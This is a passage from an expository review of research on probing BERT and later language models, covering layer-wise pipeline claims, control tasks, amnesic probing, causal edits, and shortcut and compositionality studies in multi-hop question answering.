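Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can use high-level information, such as who did what to whom, to correct low-level decisions. A classical pipeline doesn't do this, since its early modules settle their labels before the later ones run. The Toronto example fits their conclusion, but it also fits a simpler explanation. The word "playoffs" suggests a team by itself, so information from that word could have reached "toronto" and changed the entity label without the semantic role being involved.

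It is also unclear how common such cases are. Tenney and colleagues deliberately looked for ambiguous sentences, because most labels are uninteresting, and they don't report what share of sentences depart from the order. Still, even a few clear cases rule out the strict claim that every sentence goes through the same stages in the same sequence, leaving only a tendency across many sentences.

### Is depth the right explanation?

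In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) reached a similar conclusion with different tests. They found surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and semantics in the top layers. They also found that BERT needs its deeper layers to capture grammatical links between distant words, such as a verb and its subject.

Three years later, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined both studies in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and tested the conclusions statistically. They found that the claimed separation between layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". In their view, the earlier researchers had mainly looked for observations that confirmed their expectations. To look more widely, they built GridLoc, a probe that uses self-attention and accounts for three factors besides the layer.

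The random seed sets a probe's starting weights and other chance elements of its training. Neighbouring layers in a transformer hold similar vectors, so a probe could perform almost equally well with very different mixtures of layers, and the seed may determine which one it settles on. A centre of gravity from one training run might therefore reflect the probe as much as BERT. The training round also matters because the weights keep changing during training, so a task's apparent location could depend on when the researcher stops.

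A more basic problem is that statements such as "coreference appears at layer 16" ignore token position. The information may reach one word of a sentence several layers before it reaches another, or it may sit at a token outside the spans that edge probing examines. Using GridLoc, Niu and colleagues found other regularities that were stronger than those across layers. They conclude that BERT has a linguistic structure but that layers alone don't explain it, and they warn against "pseudo-cognitive appeals to layer depth". The warning applies directly to comparisons with people, which tend to treat a higher layer as a later moment in thought.

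The original result still has some merit. Tenney and colleagues found the same broad order using two different measures, one based on the probe's learned weights and the other on its scores. They also found it in two sizes of BERT, claimed it only as an average, and reported the exceptions. Inconclusive evidence for the order also doesn't refute it. The objection is strongest against the idea that each layer performs a specific task, and weaker against the modest claim that some kinds of information tend to become readable in earlier layers than others.

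Even the modest claim depends on how one measures it, however. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that if language processing is a pipeline, the important layer is the one where information first emerges, however long later layers pass it on. They therefore measured how much a probe gains from each layer when it already has the layer below:

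$$\text{gain}(\ell) = \text{Acc}\big([h^{(\ell)}; h^{(\ell-1)}]\big) - \text{Acc}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the probe's accuracy, and the square brackets mean that the probe receives both hidden states side by side. Kunz and Kuhlmann applied this to seven BERT models, each trained on a different language, and to two pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task should come later than the other. For the first pair, the probe tagged either words used as their most frequent part of speech or words used as a less frequent one, such as "book" in "book a table". For the second, it found either the word that a given word depends on grammatically (its parent) or the parent's own parent.

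For part-of-speech tagging, the two measures gave opposite orders. Accuracy peaked later for unusual tags than for usual ones (layer 6.1 on average, against 3.6), but the largest gain came earlier (layer 1.3, against 2.1). For both kinds of tag, the first three layers supplied about three quarters of all the gains. Parents and grandparents did follow the expected order, but only on a finer measure that compares how much the lowest layers contribute. For both, the largest gain came at about the second layer.

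Accuracy also peaked at different layers in the seven models. All had 12 layers, but accuracy on unusual tags peaked at layer 4 in one language's model and at layer 11 in another's. Kunz and Kuhlmann take this as a reason to doubt that such patterns are general, and even that probing is a valid method. Their tasks all concerned grammar, so the study doesn't test whether coreference or relations come late. It does show that a peak in accuracy in the middle of a network is poor evidence that the model performs the task there.

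One way to reconcile these findings is that the number of layers a case needs depends on how much context it requires. Most words require only their neighbours, which one or two layers of attention can provide. Others depend on a distant word, or on a word that is ambiguous until the network has processed other context, and these need more layers. Coreference would then come late on average because it contains more such cases. This fits what Jawahar and colleagues found about distant verbs and subjects, and it accounts for both the names that the probe labels at layer 1 and the Toronto example. If this is right, the average order reflects how difficult the tasks are, and gives little reason to think that BERT finishes one before starting the next.

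### From phrases to sentences

A more recent paper, *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), applies the expected layer to parts of a single task, which avoids some of the trouble of comparing unlike datasets. It studies how BERT builds up the grammar of a sentence. In "The concert caused a major stir", the main verb "caused" links to "concert" and "stir", and these links form the overall frame of the sentence. Smaller phrases attach to this frame, with "the" belonging to "concert", and "a" and "major" belonging to "stir". BERT might represent the small phrases first, the frame first, or both together.

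They used a structural probe, which looks for grammar in the distances between words. It learns a matrix $B$ that makes the distance between two word vectors match the number of grammatical links separating the words:

$$\lVert B m_i - B m_j \rVert \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j$$

As in Tenney and colleagues' cumulative probes, $m_i$ mixes all the layers up to a given depth. An algorithm then connects the words into the tree with the shortest total distance, and the score is the share of correct links. Someya and colleagues trained and tested the probe on 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences. They calculated separate expected layers for the frame and for the phrases, and repeated the training with five random seeds, which addresses part of the criticism from Niu and colleagues.

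In both sizes of BERT, the frame had the highest expected layer in every type of sentence, and the phrases came lower. The researchers call this a bottom-up derivation, in which BERT first represents the phrases and gradually combines them into the whole. This is some of the better evidence for an order across layers, since the same probe finds both the phrases and the frame in the same sentences. The frame may still come later partly because it is harder to identify, since the main verb can be several words away from the noun it links to, while "the" nearly always belongs to a noun just after it. The frame does become readable later, but this doesn't show that BERT uses the phrases to construct it.

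Someya and colleagues then looked for a connection with behaviour. They took 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked which version BERT considered more probable. The singular noun "architect" just before the verb can mislead a model into preferring "avoids". BERT-base preferred the grammatical sentence in 984 pairs. Comparing successes with failures, they found that success was related to the depth at which the frame became readable, even when the final structure was correct. They infer that there is an optimal time to bring the parts of a sentence together. This goes further than most probing work, but the result is a correlation and rests on only 16 failures.

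They chose the word "derivation" over "parsing" because the order they describe runs up through the layers, not from left to right through the text. They concentrated on BERT for the same reason, since in a model such as GPT-2 the structure also grows from one token to the next, which their method can't trace.

### Newer models

The broadest test of whether these findings carry over to later language models is *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1, a left-to-right model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The paper's scope changed more than once. The August 2025 version covered two properties of single words. An intermediate version added eight tasks and reported that modern models follow the classical order: parts of speech and dependencies in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and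 relations in the later ones. It reported this order in BERT and in two much newer models, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

When Li and Subramani published the study at a conference in July 2026, they returned to the two properties and dropped the eight tasks. The ordering result therefore appears only in a superseded version. Until someone publishes a full account of it, the result is weak evidence that the order isn't peculiar to BERT.

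The final study examined two properties of a word, its lexeme ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as the past tense). At five depths from the bottom to the top of the network, a simple probe identified inflection with 93 to 98% accuracy in BERT-base and 91 to 98% in Llama. A property like this can't be assigned a position in a sequence, because the probe can identify it almost from the start and the network retains it throughout. The probe can identify it that early because the form of the word usually indicates its inflection.

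The probe's accuracy on lexemes fell from 86% at the bottom of BERT-base to 51% at the top, and from 86% to 75% in Llama. A control experiment weakens the case that this decline shows the network moving from the word itself towards its meaning in context. Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels must be memorising words. For inflection in BERT-base, accuracy was 35 to 61 percentage points higher on the real labels than on the random ones, depending on the layer. For lexemes, the difference was only 9 to 13 points. Most of the probe's success with lexemes therefore came from memorising, so the decline in its accuracy may have little to do with how the model represents them.

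Studies of this breadth are rare. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, covering work up to July 2025. Of the results in its database, 30% are for BERT alone and 58% are for BERT and its variants. Most of the studies are on English, and only 13% examine both left-to-right and bidirectional models. Coreference matters most to the claim that a semantic stage comes late, but it has been studied much less than parts of speech or agreement.

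Graichen and colleagues draw on earlier reviews that place much of a model's syntactic information in its middle layers, which agrees with the broad pattern from 2019. In their own newer review, they are more cautious about how models process syntax, because most studies only observe the models. Just 19% of the studies changed something inside a model to see what would happen. The number of probing studies on models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of probing. Graichen and colleagues suggest that researchers had become more aware of the method's limits, chiefly that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from it.

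## Whether models use the information that probes find

A probe that predicts "place" from the hidden state for "Dallas" may have found information that the model never uses. Because a probe is a trained classifier, it may also have learned the label from its own training examples rather than found it in the hidden state.

A failed probe is inconclusive too. Suppose a model records that two names refer to the same person by giving two numbers in a hidden state the same sign. A linear probe, which classifies using a weighted sum of the numbers, can't distinguish matching signs from opposite ones, but a later layer could.

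### Random labels

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on meaningless labels, as Li and Subramani later did. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe chooses one of 45 tags for each word. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary received one of those tags at random and kept it wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

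$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The model was ELMo, a predecessor of BERT built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the second could have got nearly all of its score by memorising each word's usual tag. Edge probing, the method used in both 2019 studies of BERT's layers, also uses a classifier with a hidden layer.

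Selectivity was lower when the probe had to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real links and 93.0% on the random ones. This result matters for coreference and relations, which also link two expressions. The random rule was easy to learn, though, because a given word always pointed to the same place, either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

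Correcting for memorisation by the probe can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This is another reason not to infer the order of sub-tasks from accuracy alone.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a learned prompt, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the study by this measure, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. But hidden states encode which word is present, which makes even a random label for each word easier to learn.

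*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes judging a probe by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, rather than by accuracy. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs a longer message than one that doesn't, even if both are equally accurate.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe might have recovered only a hidden state's position in the chain of thought. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes outperformed it. Such a result is good evidence that the hidden states contain the information,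 but it does not show whether the model uses it.

### Properties that could not help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used training data in which a chosen property was useless for the task. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample of the original data.

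Probes then had to tell past from present in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. On one of the LSTM models, the probe scored 82.79% when the model had been trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.93% when it had been trained on mixed pairs. Results were similar for probes that had to tell whether the subject or the object was singular or plural. Memorisation can't explain these results, because the probes' test sentences used different key words from their training sentences.

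Much of the information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4% for the same kind of model trained on the full data. This confound is probably larger for BERT, because its whole network is pre-trained, not only its word vectors. Fine-tuning BERT on questions barely changed its probe scores for entities, coreference and relations. We would expect this if the scores mainly reflect pre-training, whether or not the model uses that information to answer.

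The researchers also built an artificial task to test whether a model would retain pure noise. The task was to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". In half of the strings, they inserted a "c" at a random place, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe still detected the "c" well above chance, though less well when the model's hidden states were smaller. Models seem to retain useless information partly because their hidden states have spare room.

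These experiments show that a probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use, but not how often this happens. None of the models tested was a transformer.

### Removing a property

A more direct test is to delete the property and see what the model can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT-base as it predicted words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the part of every hidden state that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a probe could barely do better than always guessing the most common label.

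The removal step is a projection. If the probe relies on a direction $w$ of length one, each hidden state $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

In an invented example, each hidden state $h$ has only two numbers, and a probe with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ labels a name as a place if $w \cdot h$ is positive and as a person if it is negative.

| Name | $h$ | $w \cdot h$ | $h'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) |
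| Texas | (11, −2) | 5 | (8, −6) |
| Emily | (1, −7) | −5 | (4, −3) |

After the projection, $w \cdot h'$ is zero for all three names, so the probe can no longer distinguish places from people. Dallas and Texas still differ, because they differed in a direction that the probe does not use. But Dallas and Emily are now identical, so the model has also lost any other information that distinguished them.

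BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers, which makes such a complete collision less likely, but the losses accumulate because a probe for many labels relies on many directions and each round removes all of them. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal of that size would do. In the other, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output stage to see whether the missing property accounted for the damage.

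Before any information was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Its accuracy was this high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input in the main experiment.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Dimensions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
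| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity labels | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase beginnings | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase endings | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find but the model doesn't seem to use. A probe finds them easily, yet removing them from BERT's last layer made its predictions slightly better. The researchers suggest that BERT may have used them in earlier layers. Entity labels do seem to matter. Removing them lowered accuracy by about eleven points, while random removal lowered it by less than two, and restoring the labels reversed the loss. The pattern held when the word was hidden from BERT, with removal of the entity labels lowering accuracy from 57.7% to 48.4%.

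The result for dependency labels shows very little, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 already ruins the model.

Removing a property from one layer at a time gave results that partly conflict with the order found by probes. Probing had placed parts of speech earliest, but when the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell by 41 points. When the word was hidden, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes recovered parts of speech accurately only towards the end. BERT therefore apparently depended on information at layer 3 that a linear probe recovered poorly.

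A less interesting explanation for the peak at layer 11 is that few layers remained to restore the removed information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers recovered to within 6 to 13 points of its usual level. After removal from a higher layer, it remained 17 to 46 points below that level. For later layers to restore the information at all, it must have either survived in a non-linear form or been recomputed from other information.

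### Removing too much or too little

Repeated projection can remove more information than intended. After Elazar and colleagues used it to remove dependency labels, restoring the correct labels raised word-prediction accuracy only to 73.8%, so the projection must have removed other information too.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces repeated projection with two gentler methods. Mean projection removes only the difference between the labels' average hidden states, and LEACE makes the smallest change that blocks every linear probe. The paper's hypothesis is that both will remove the target information more precisely and so give clearer results. The risk of excess damage is greatest for findings that involved removing hundreds of dimensions. Removing entity labels took 133 dimensions, and the random control for that removal did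 little damage.

The opposite mistake is to remove too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) says in its subtitle that deleting a single direction "is not a necessity test". A model may store the same information elsewhere, and this mattered in a question-answering model.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, edited grammatical information instead of deleting it. They used ambiguous sentences, such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by a question about who had the telescope. They adjusted the hidden states until a probe's output matched one of the two grammatical structures, then ran the remaining layers. The edits shifted the predictions of a BERT trained to predict words as the chosen structure required. In a BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, the probes were accurate, but the edits had no consistent effect on the answers. They concluded that this model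 might not use syntax.

A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* They first estimated how much the hidden states of a question-answering BERT revealed about each word's depth in the grammatical tree. The two halves of each hidden-state vector carried 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information), and the whole vector carried 2.8, so nearly all the information about depth was present in both halves. A probe might therefore use one copy while the model uses the other, in which case editing the probe's copy would not change the model's answers.

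They trained new probes with random parts of the hidden state blanked out, which forced the probes to draw on every copy of the information. Edits made with these probes did change the answers to questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The effect was smaller for two other kinds of ambiguity. On 288 questions where grammar determined the answer, editing the hidden states towards the correct structure improved the model's score. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information the probes find, because general damage to the hidden states would be unlikely to improve its answers.

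The same edits had almost no effect on two BERT models trained for inference, so the result for question answering doesn't extend to every task. It also complicates Ravichander and colleagues' argument that a model doesn't need a property if it stays accurate while that property is suppressed. This is true only if the suppression reached every copy of the property.

### Probe scores and performance

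If models use the grammatical information that probes find, models with better probe scores might be expected to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this on 32 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on each model to recover the grammatical links in a sentence. They then measured how often the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart, using 67 test sets of 1,000 pairs each.

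None of the three kinds of syntax probe predicted overall performance. The best accounted for about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. Probe results were significantly related to performance in only one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words like "herself" with the nouns they refer to. That relationship may be a coincidence, since a control probe that recovered only similarities in word meaning also predicted success on a test of irregular word forms.

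Agarwal and colleagues also checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe had found the link that a pair tested, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of four difficult test sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only about 40 to 60% of cases for most models. The study shows that a probe score is a poor guide to how well a model handles syntax. It doesn't show that models ignore syntax, because a sample of 32 models could miss a moderate relationship and the researchers changed nothing inside the models.

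Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address a different weakness, which is that properties overlap. "The" is nearly always an article, so a probe that recognises the word gets its grammatical category for free. Their encoding probe works in reverse, reconstructing the hidden states from a list of linguistic features. They then leave out one set of features, such as syntax, and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

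$$\text{contribution of syntax} = U(\text{all features except syntax}) - U(\text{all features})$$

Here $U$ is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the features don't explain. For BERT, leaving out syntax made the reconstruction worse even when the features still included the words, so syntax explains some variation that word identity doesn't. Leaving out the words made the reconstruction worse by a larger amount.

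The two kinds of probe differed most on a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the model's top layers, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational. A property's share of the variation does not show how much it affects the answer, if at all.

### What a well-controlled probe establishes

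In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) concludes that good controls allow relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one set of hidden states than from another. He also gives an example of probing that proved useful. Findings that lower layers handle local matters and higher layers global ones helped to motivate a faster question-answering model, whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately. But he adds that there are few such successes.

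Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, offer a stronger defence of probing. They argue that if the same kind of probe reads two sets of vectors of equal size, any difference in score must come from the vectors, even if the probe itself contributes to the scores. They also deleted more and more weights from language models and compared the resulting versions. Probe scores mostly fell as word prediction got worse. If linguistic information were a by-product of spare capacity, deletion should have removed it while word prediction stayed good. Finally, they give a mathematical argument that removing information about a linguistic property must harm word prediction, and that the harm is greater the more closely the property is tied to the text.

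This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' result, but they compared different intact models, whereas Nikoulina and colleagues compared damaged copies of one model, and heavy damage may lower every score together. The mathematical argument also concerns word prediction, where almost any property of a text is useful somewhere. A model can often answer a question without using most of what it knows about the passage.

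### Entities, coreference and relations

The best evidence that a model uses the results of any of these sub-tasks is that BERT got worse at predicting words when Elazar and colleagues removed information about entity labels from it. They didn't test coreference or relations.

In question answering, the second study by Tucker and colleagues supplies direct evidence of use, but only for syntax, and by editing instead of removal. There appears to be no published test that removes entity labels, coreference or relations from a question-answering model and then checks its answers. (Experiments on two-hop questions do replace or delete an intermediate answer, which is a different kind of information.)

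For coreference, the nearest substitute is *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021), which used Quoref, a dataset of questions meant to require coreference. When the pre-trained network was frozen, so that it couldn't adapt to the task, the model got an F1 score of 10.23. Fine-tuning the network raised this to 69.53, but a coreference probe's score rose only from 81.68 to 83.11, which is within the variation between runs.

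Some Quoref questions may not need coreference, so the researchers replaced the pronouns in each passage with random strings and excluded the questions that a model could still answer. On the rest, fine-tuning still raised the score from 7.00 to 38.57. Either the model learned to use coreference information that was already there, or it learned to find the answers in some other way, and probing can't show which. If deleting coreference information hurt the model much more on questions that depend on pronouns than on the others, the first explanation would be more likely.

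## Testing answers: sub-questions, shortcuts and multi-step questions

The Quoref experiment used the model's answers as well as probes. Tests based on answers don't require access to hidden states. They can't show which layer carries out a step, but they can show that a model answers correctly without a step that the question seems to require.

If a model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first working out the state, it should also be able to answer "Which state contains Dallas?" If such a model takes its facts from a text, it should fail when someone removes the sentence that places Dallas in Texas. Researchers began testing such predictions soon after HotpotQA appeared, and the results did not support either one well.

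### Answering without all the facts

HotpotQA's crowdworkers wrote questions meant to require two paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a single-paragraph BERT model that cannot combine paragraphs, because it reads the question with only one of the ten at a time. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and scores how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph where that score is lowest.

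This model reached an F1 of 67.1, when the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.8. It also did better than van Aken and colleagues' BERT, which scored 56.8 and could read the relevant paragraphs side by side. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since van Aken and colleagues shortened the texts and left out yes/no questions.)

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to combine two paragraphs, one saying that the reserve protects bonobos and another that the bonobo used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a model has little need for the fact about the reserve. Models can answer many questions largely by matching the type of answer. When Min and colleagues kept only five tokens of each question, starting from the question word, F1 fell only to 52.1.

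They also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, with the ten paragraphs in view. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distracting paragraphs were too weak, as with the bonobo. In 26, the question contained more information than necessary. One of these asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the description is unnecessary because the company has only one founder. Eight needed only a single sentence, and four had wrong or ambiguous answers. HotpotQA's creators had found that just 6% of questions needed only one paragraph, but they were judging what a question asks for, while Min and colleagues were judging what it takes to find the answer.

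Questions that compare two things were better tests of multi-step reasoning. Single-paragraph BERT did little better than guessing on those that clearly required both paragraphs, such as which of two writers was born first.

People can take these shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing, who scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. A different group, who were missing one of the two necessary paragraphs, scored 82.1. So skipping the first step doesn't necessarily make a model different from people. But the second group had no choice, so the result doesn't show how people read when they have both paragraphs.

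Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested models that scored each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence, then picked the one most likely to contain the answer. On HotpotQA, the better of two models picked a sentence containing the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method would answer questions, because finding the sentence is easier than extracting the answer from it.

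Their example is a question about the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. A reader is meant to learn first that the family runs the Oberoi Group. But the sentence that names Delhi also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so matching words with the question is enough to find the answer.

Questions in WikiHop, another dataset built to require several documents, can often be answered without reading any. Each question comes with a list of possible answers, and a model that saw only the question and the list chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Three published systems that read the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%.

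All of these models were deliberately limited. Their results show that a system can score well on such datasets without combining facts, but an ordinary system that can see everything might still combine them.

### Planting a false trail

In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested ordinary systems. Of the 50 bridge questions they examined from HotpotQA, 26 had a shortcut that bypassed the first step. They then wrote a program that adds misleading paragraphs to block such shortcuts.

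In one example, the question is where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. He worked for Tata Consultancy Services, which is headquartered in Mumbai. None of the distracting paragraphs mentions a headquarters, so a model can skip Warrier and look for the word "headquartered". The program copies the paragraph about Tata, changes "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replaces the company's name with an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit". The correct answer is still Mumbai, because nothing connects Warrier to this new company. A model that follows the chain from Warrier to his employer can ignore the copy, but one that looks for "headquartered" now has two candidates. The model that Jiang and Bansal tested switched its answer to Delhi.

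This test covered four models. The baseline was a strong model from before BERT. Another had two steps built in, with a component that focused on a different part of the question at each step. The other two were versions of these models trained to mark the supporting facts as well as answer. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Model | Original paragraphs | With false paragraphs | With false paragraphs, after training on similar ones |
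|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Baseline, marking supporting facts | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-step model | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-step model, marking supporting facts | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The baseline lost more than a third of its correct answers, which is good evidence that it had relied on shortcuts. The two-step model lost more than a quarter of its correct answers. Evidently, a two-step design doesn't force a model to use the steps for the two facts the question requires if an easier method works on the training data.

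The recovery in the last column may partly reflect models learning to follow the chain once the shortcut stops working, but it doesn't establish this on its own. Min and colleagues ran a similar test on their single-paragraph BERT, using real Wikipedia paragraphs that were likely to mislead it. F1 dropped from 67.1 to 46.8, and retraining on such paragraphs raised it to 60.1. That model cannot connect two paragraphs, so it can only have learned better shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal's false paragraphs are harder to rule out with shortcuts, since each is almost identical to the true one. They also added a real document under each borrowed title, so that models couldn't identify the copy by its out-of-place title.

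### Right on the whole, wrong on the parts

The other prediction was that a model that can answer a whole question should also answer its parts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...?*, used a program to split HotpotQA bridge questions in two, and human annotators checked and corrected 1,000 of the results.

One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. Tang and colleagues found that one system answered 1999 both to this question and to a version that named the film. But when they asked it to identify the film, it answered *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film mentioned in one of the distracting paragraphs.

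Three leading systems each got at least one sub-question wrong for 49.8 to 60.4% of the multi-step questions they answered correctly. These figures use exact match, a strict measure that rejects "1986 to 2013" where the expected answer is "from 1986 to 2013". On Tang and colleagues' looser measure, the rates are still about 38 to 49%. One of the three systems, DecompRC, is designed to split questions into sub-questions, yet by exact match it got at least one sub-question wrong for half of the questions it answered correctly.

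The most common pattern by far was to get the first sub-question wrong and the second right. We'd expect this from a model that goes straight to the words around the answer, and Tang and colleagues found that those words often closely resembled the second sub-question.

Another explanation is that the systems had trained on long, two-part questions, so the short ones were unfamiliar. A system might then use a fact to answer a long question but fail to give it when asked directly. Later work on a language model suggests this happens.

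Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, repeated the test on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They first discarded every question that their models could answer with one of the necessary documents missing, which removes the most common shortcuts. They then translated the questions and documents into four other languages. When everything was in English, Gemma got one or both parts wrong for 12% of the questions it answered correctly. When the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, it got only the first part wrong for 33% of the questions it answered correctly.

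For these cases, Meng and colleagues then deleted the documents' words to see how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The document with the bridge entity accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. In most of the cases with an English question, it accounted for more than when Gemma had answered both parts correctly. So Gemma used that document even where it couldn't name the bridge when asked, though it may have used something other than the bridge. Adding distracting documents on similar topics did more harm than adding unrelated ones, which could mean that Gemma relied partly on a rough match of topic. Either way, a wrong answer to a sub-question doesn't prove that the model skipped the step.

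### The compositionality gap

The reverse failure is to know both parts and still miss the whole. This has a name, the compositionality gap, which Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace to Press and colleagues. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of failures among the questions whose parts the model can answer:

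$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{number with both parts right and the whole wrong}}{\text{number with both parts right}}$$

Suppose a model attempts 100 two-hop questions, and separately the two parts of each, with these invented results.

| | Whole right | Whole wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 36 | 24 |
| At least one part wrong | 6 | 34 |

The gap is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Tang and colleagues' failure rate comes from the left-hand column and is 6 out of 42, or 14%. Neither number can be worked out from the model's overall accuracy, which is 42%. If further training taught the model more facts, so that it knew both parts of 80 questions and answered 48 of those full questions correctly, its accuracy would rise but the gap would still be 40%. The gap is meant to measure how well a model combines facts, separately from how many it knows.

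Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on newer models with 18 tasks, some about facts and others about words or numbers. In one, they showed a model ten book titles, each followed by the year of its author's birth, and then gave it another title. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed on 20 to 100% of the cases whose parts it could do, depending on the task. Across tasks, how often it could do the parts did not correlate with how often it could combine them.

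Khandelwal and Pavlick tried more models on four of the tasks. The gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but the instruction-tuned version of the largest did no better than the 70-billion model. Models that write out their reasoning did better. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that nobody outside OpenAI can be sure what caused that difference.

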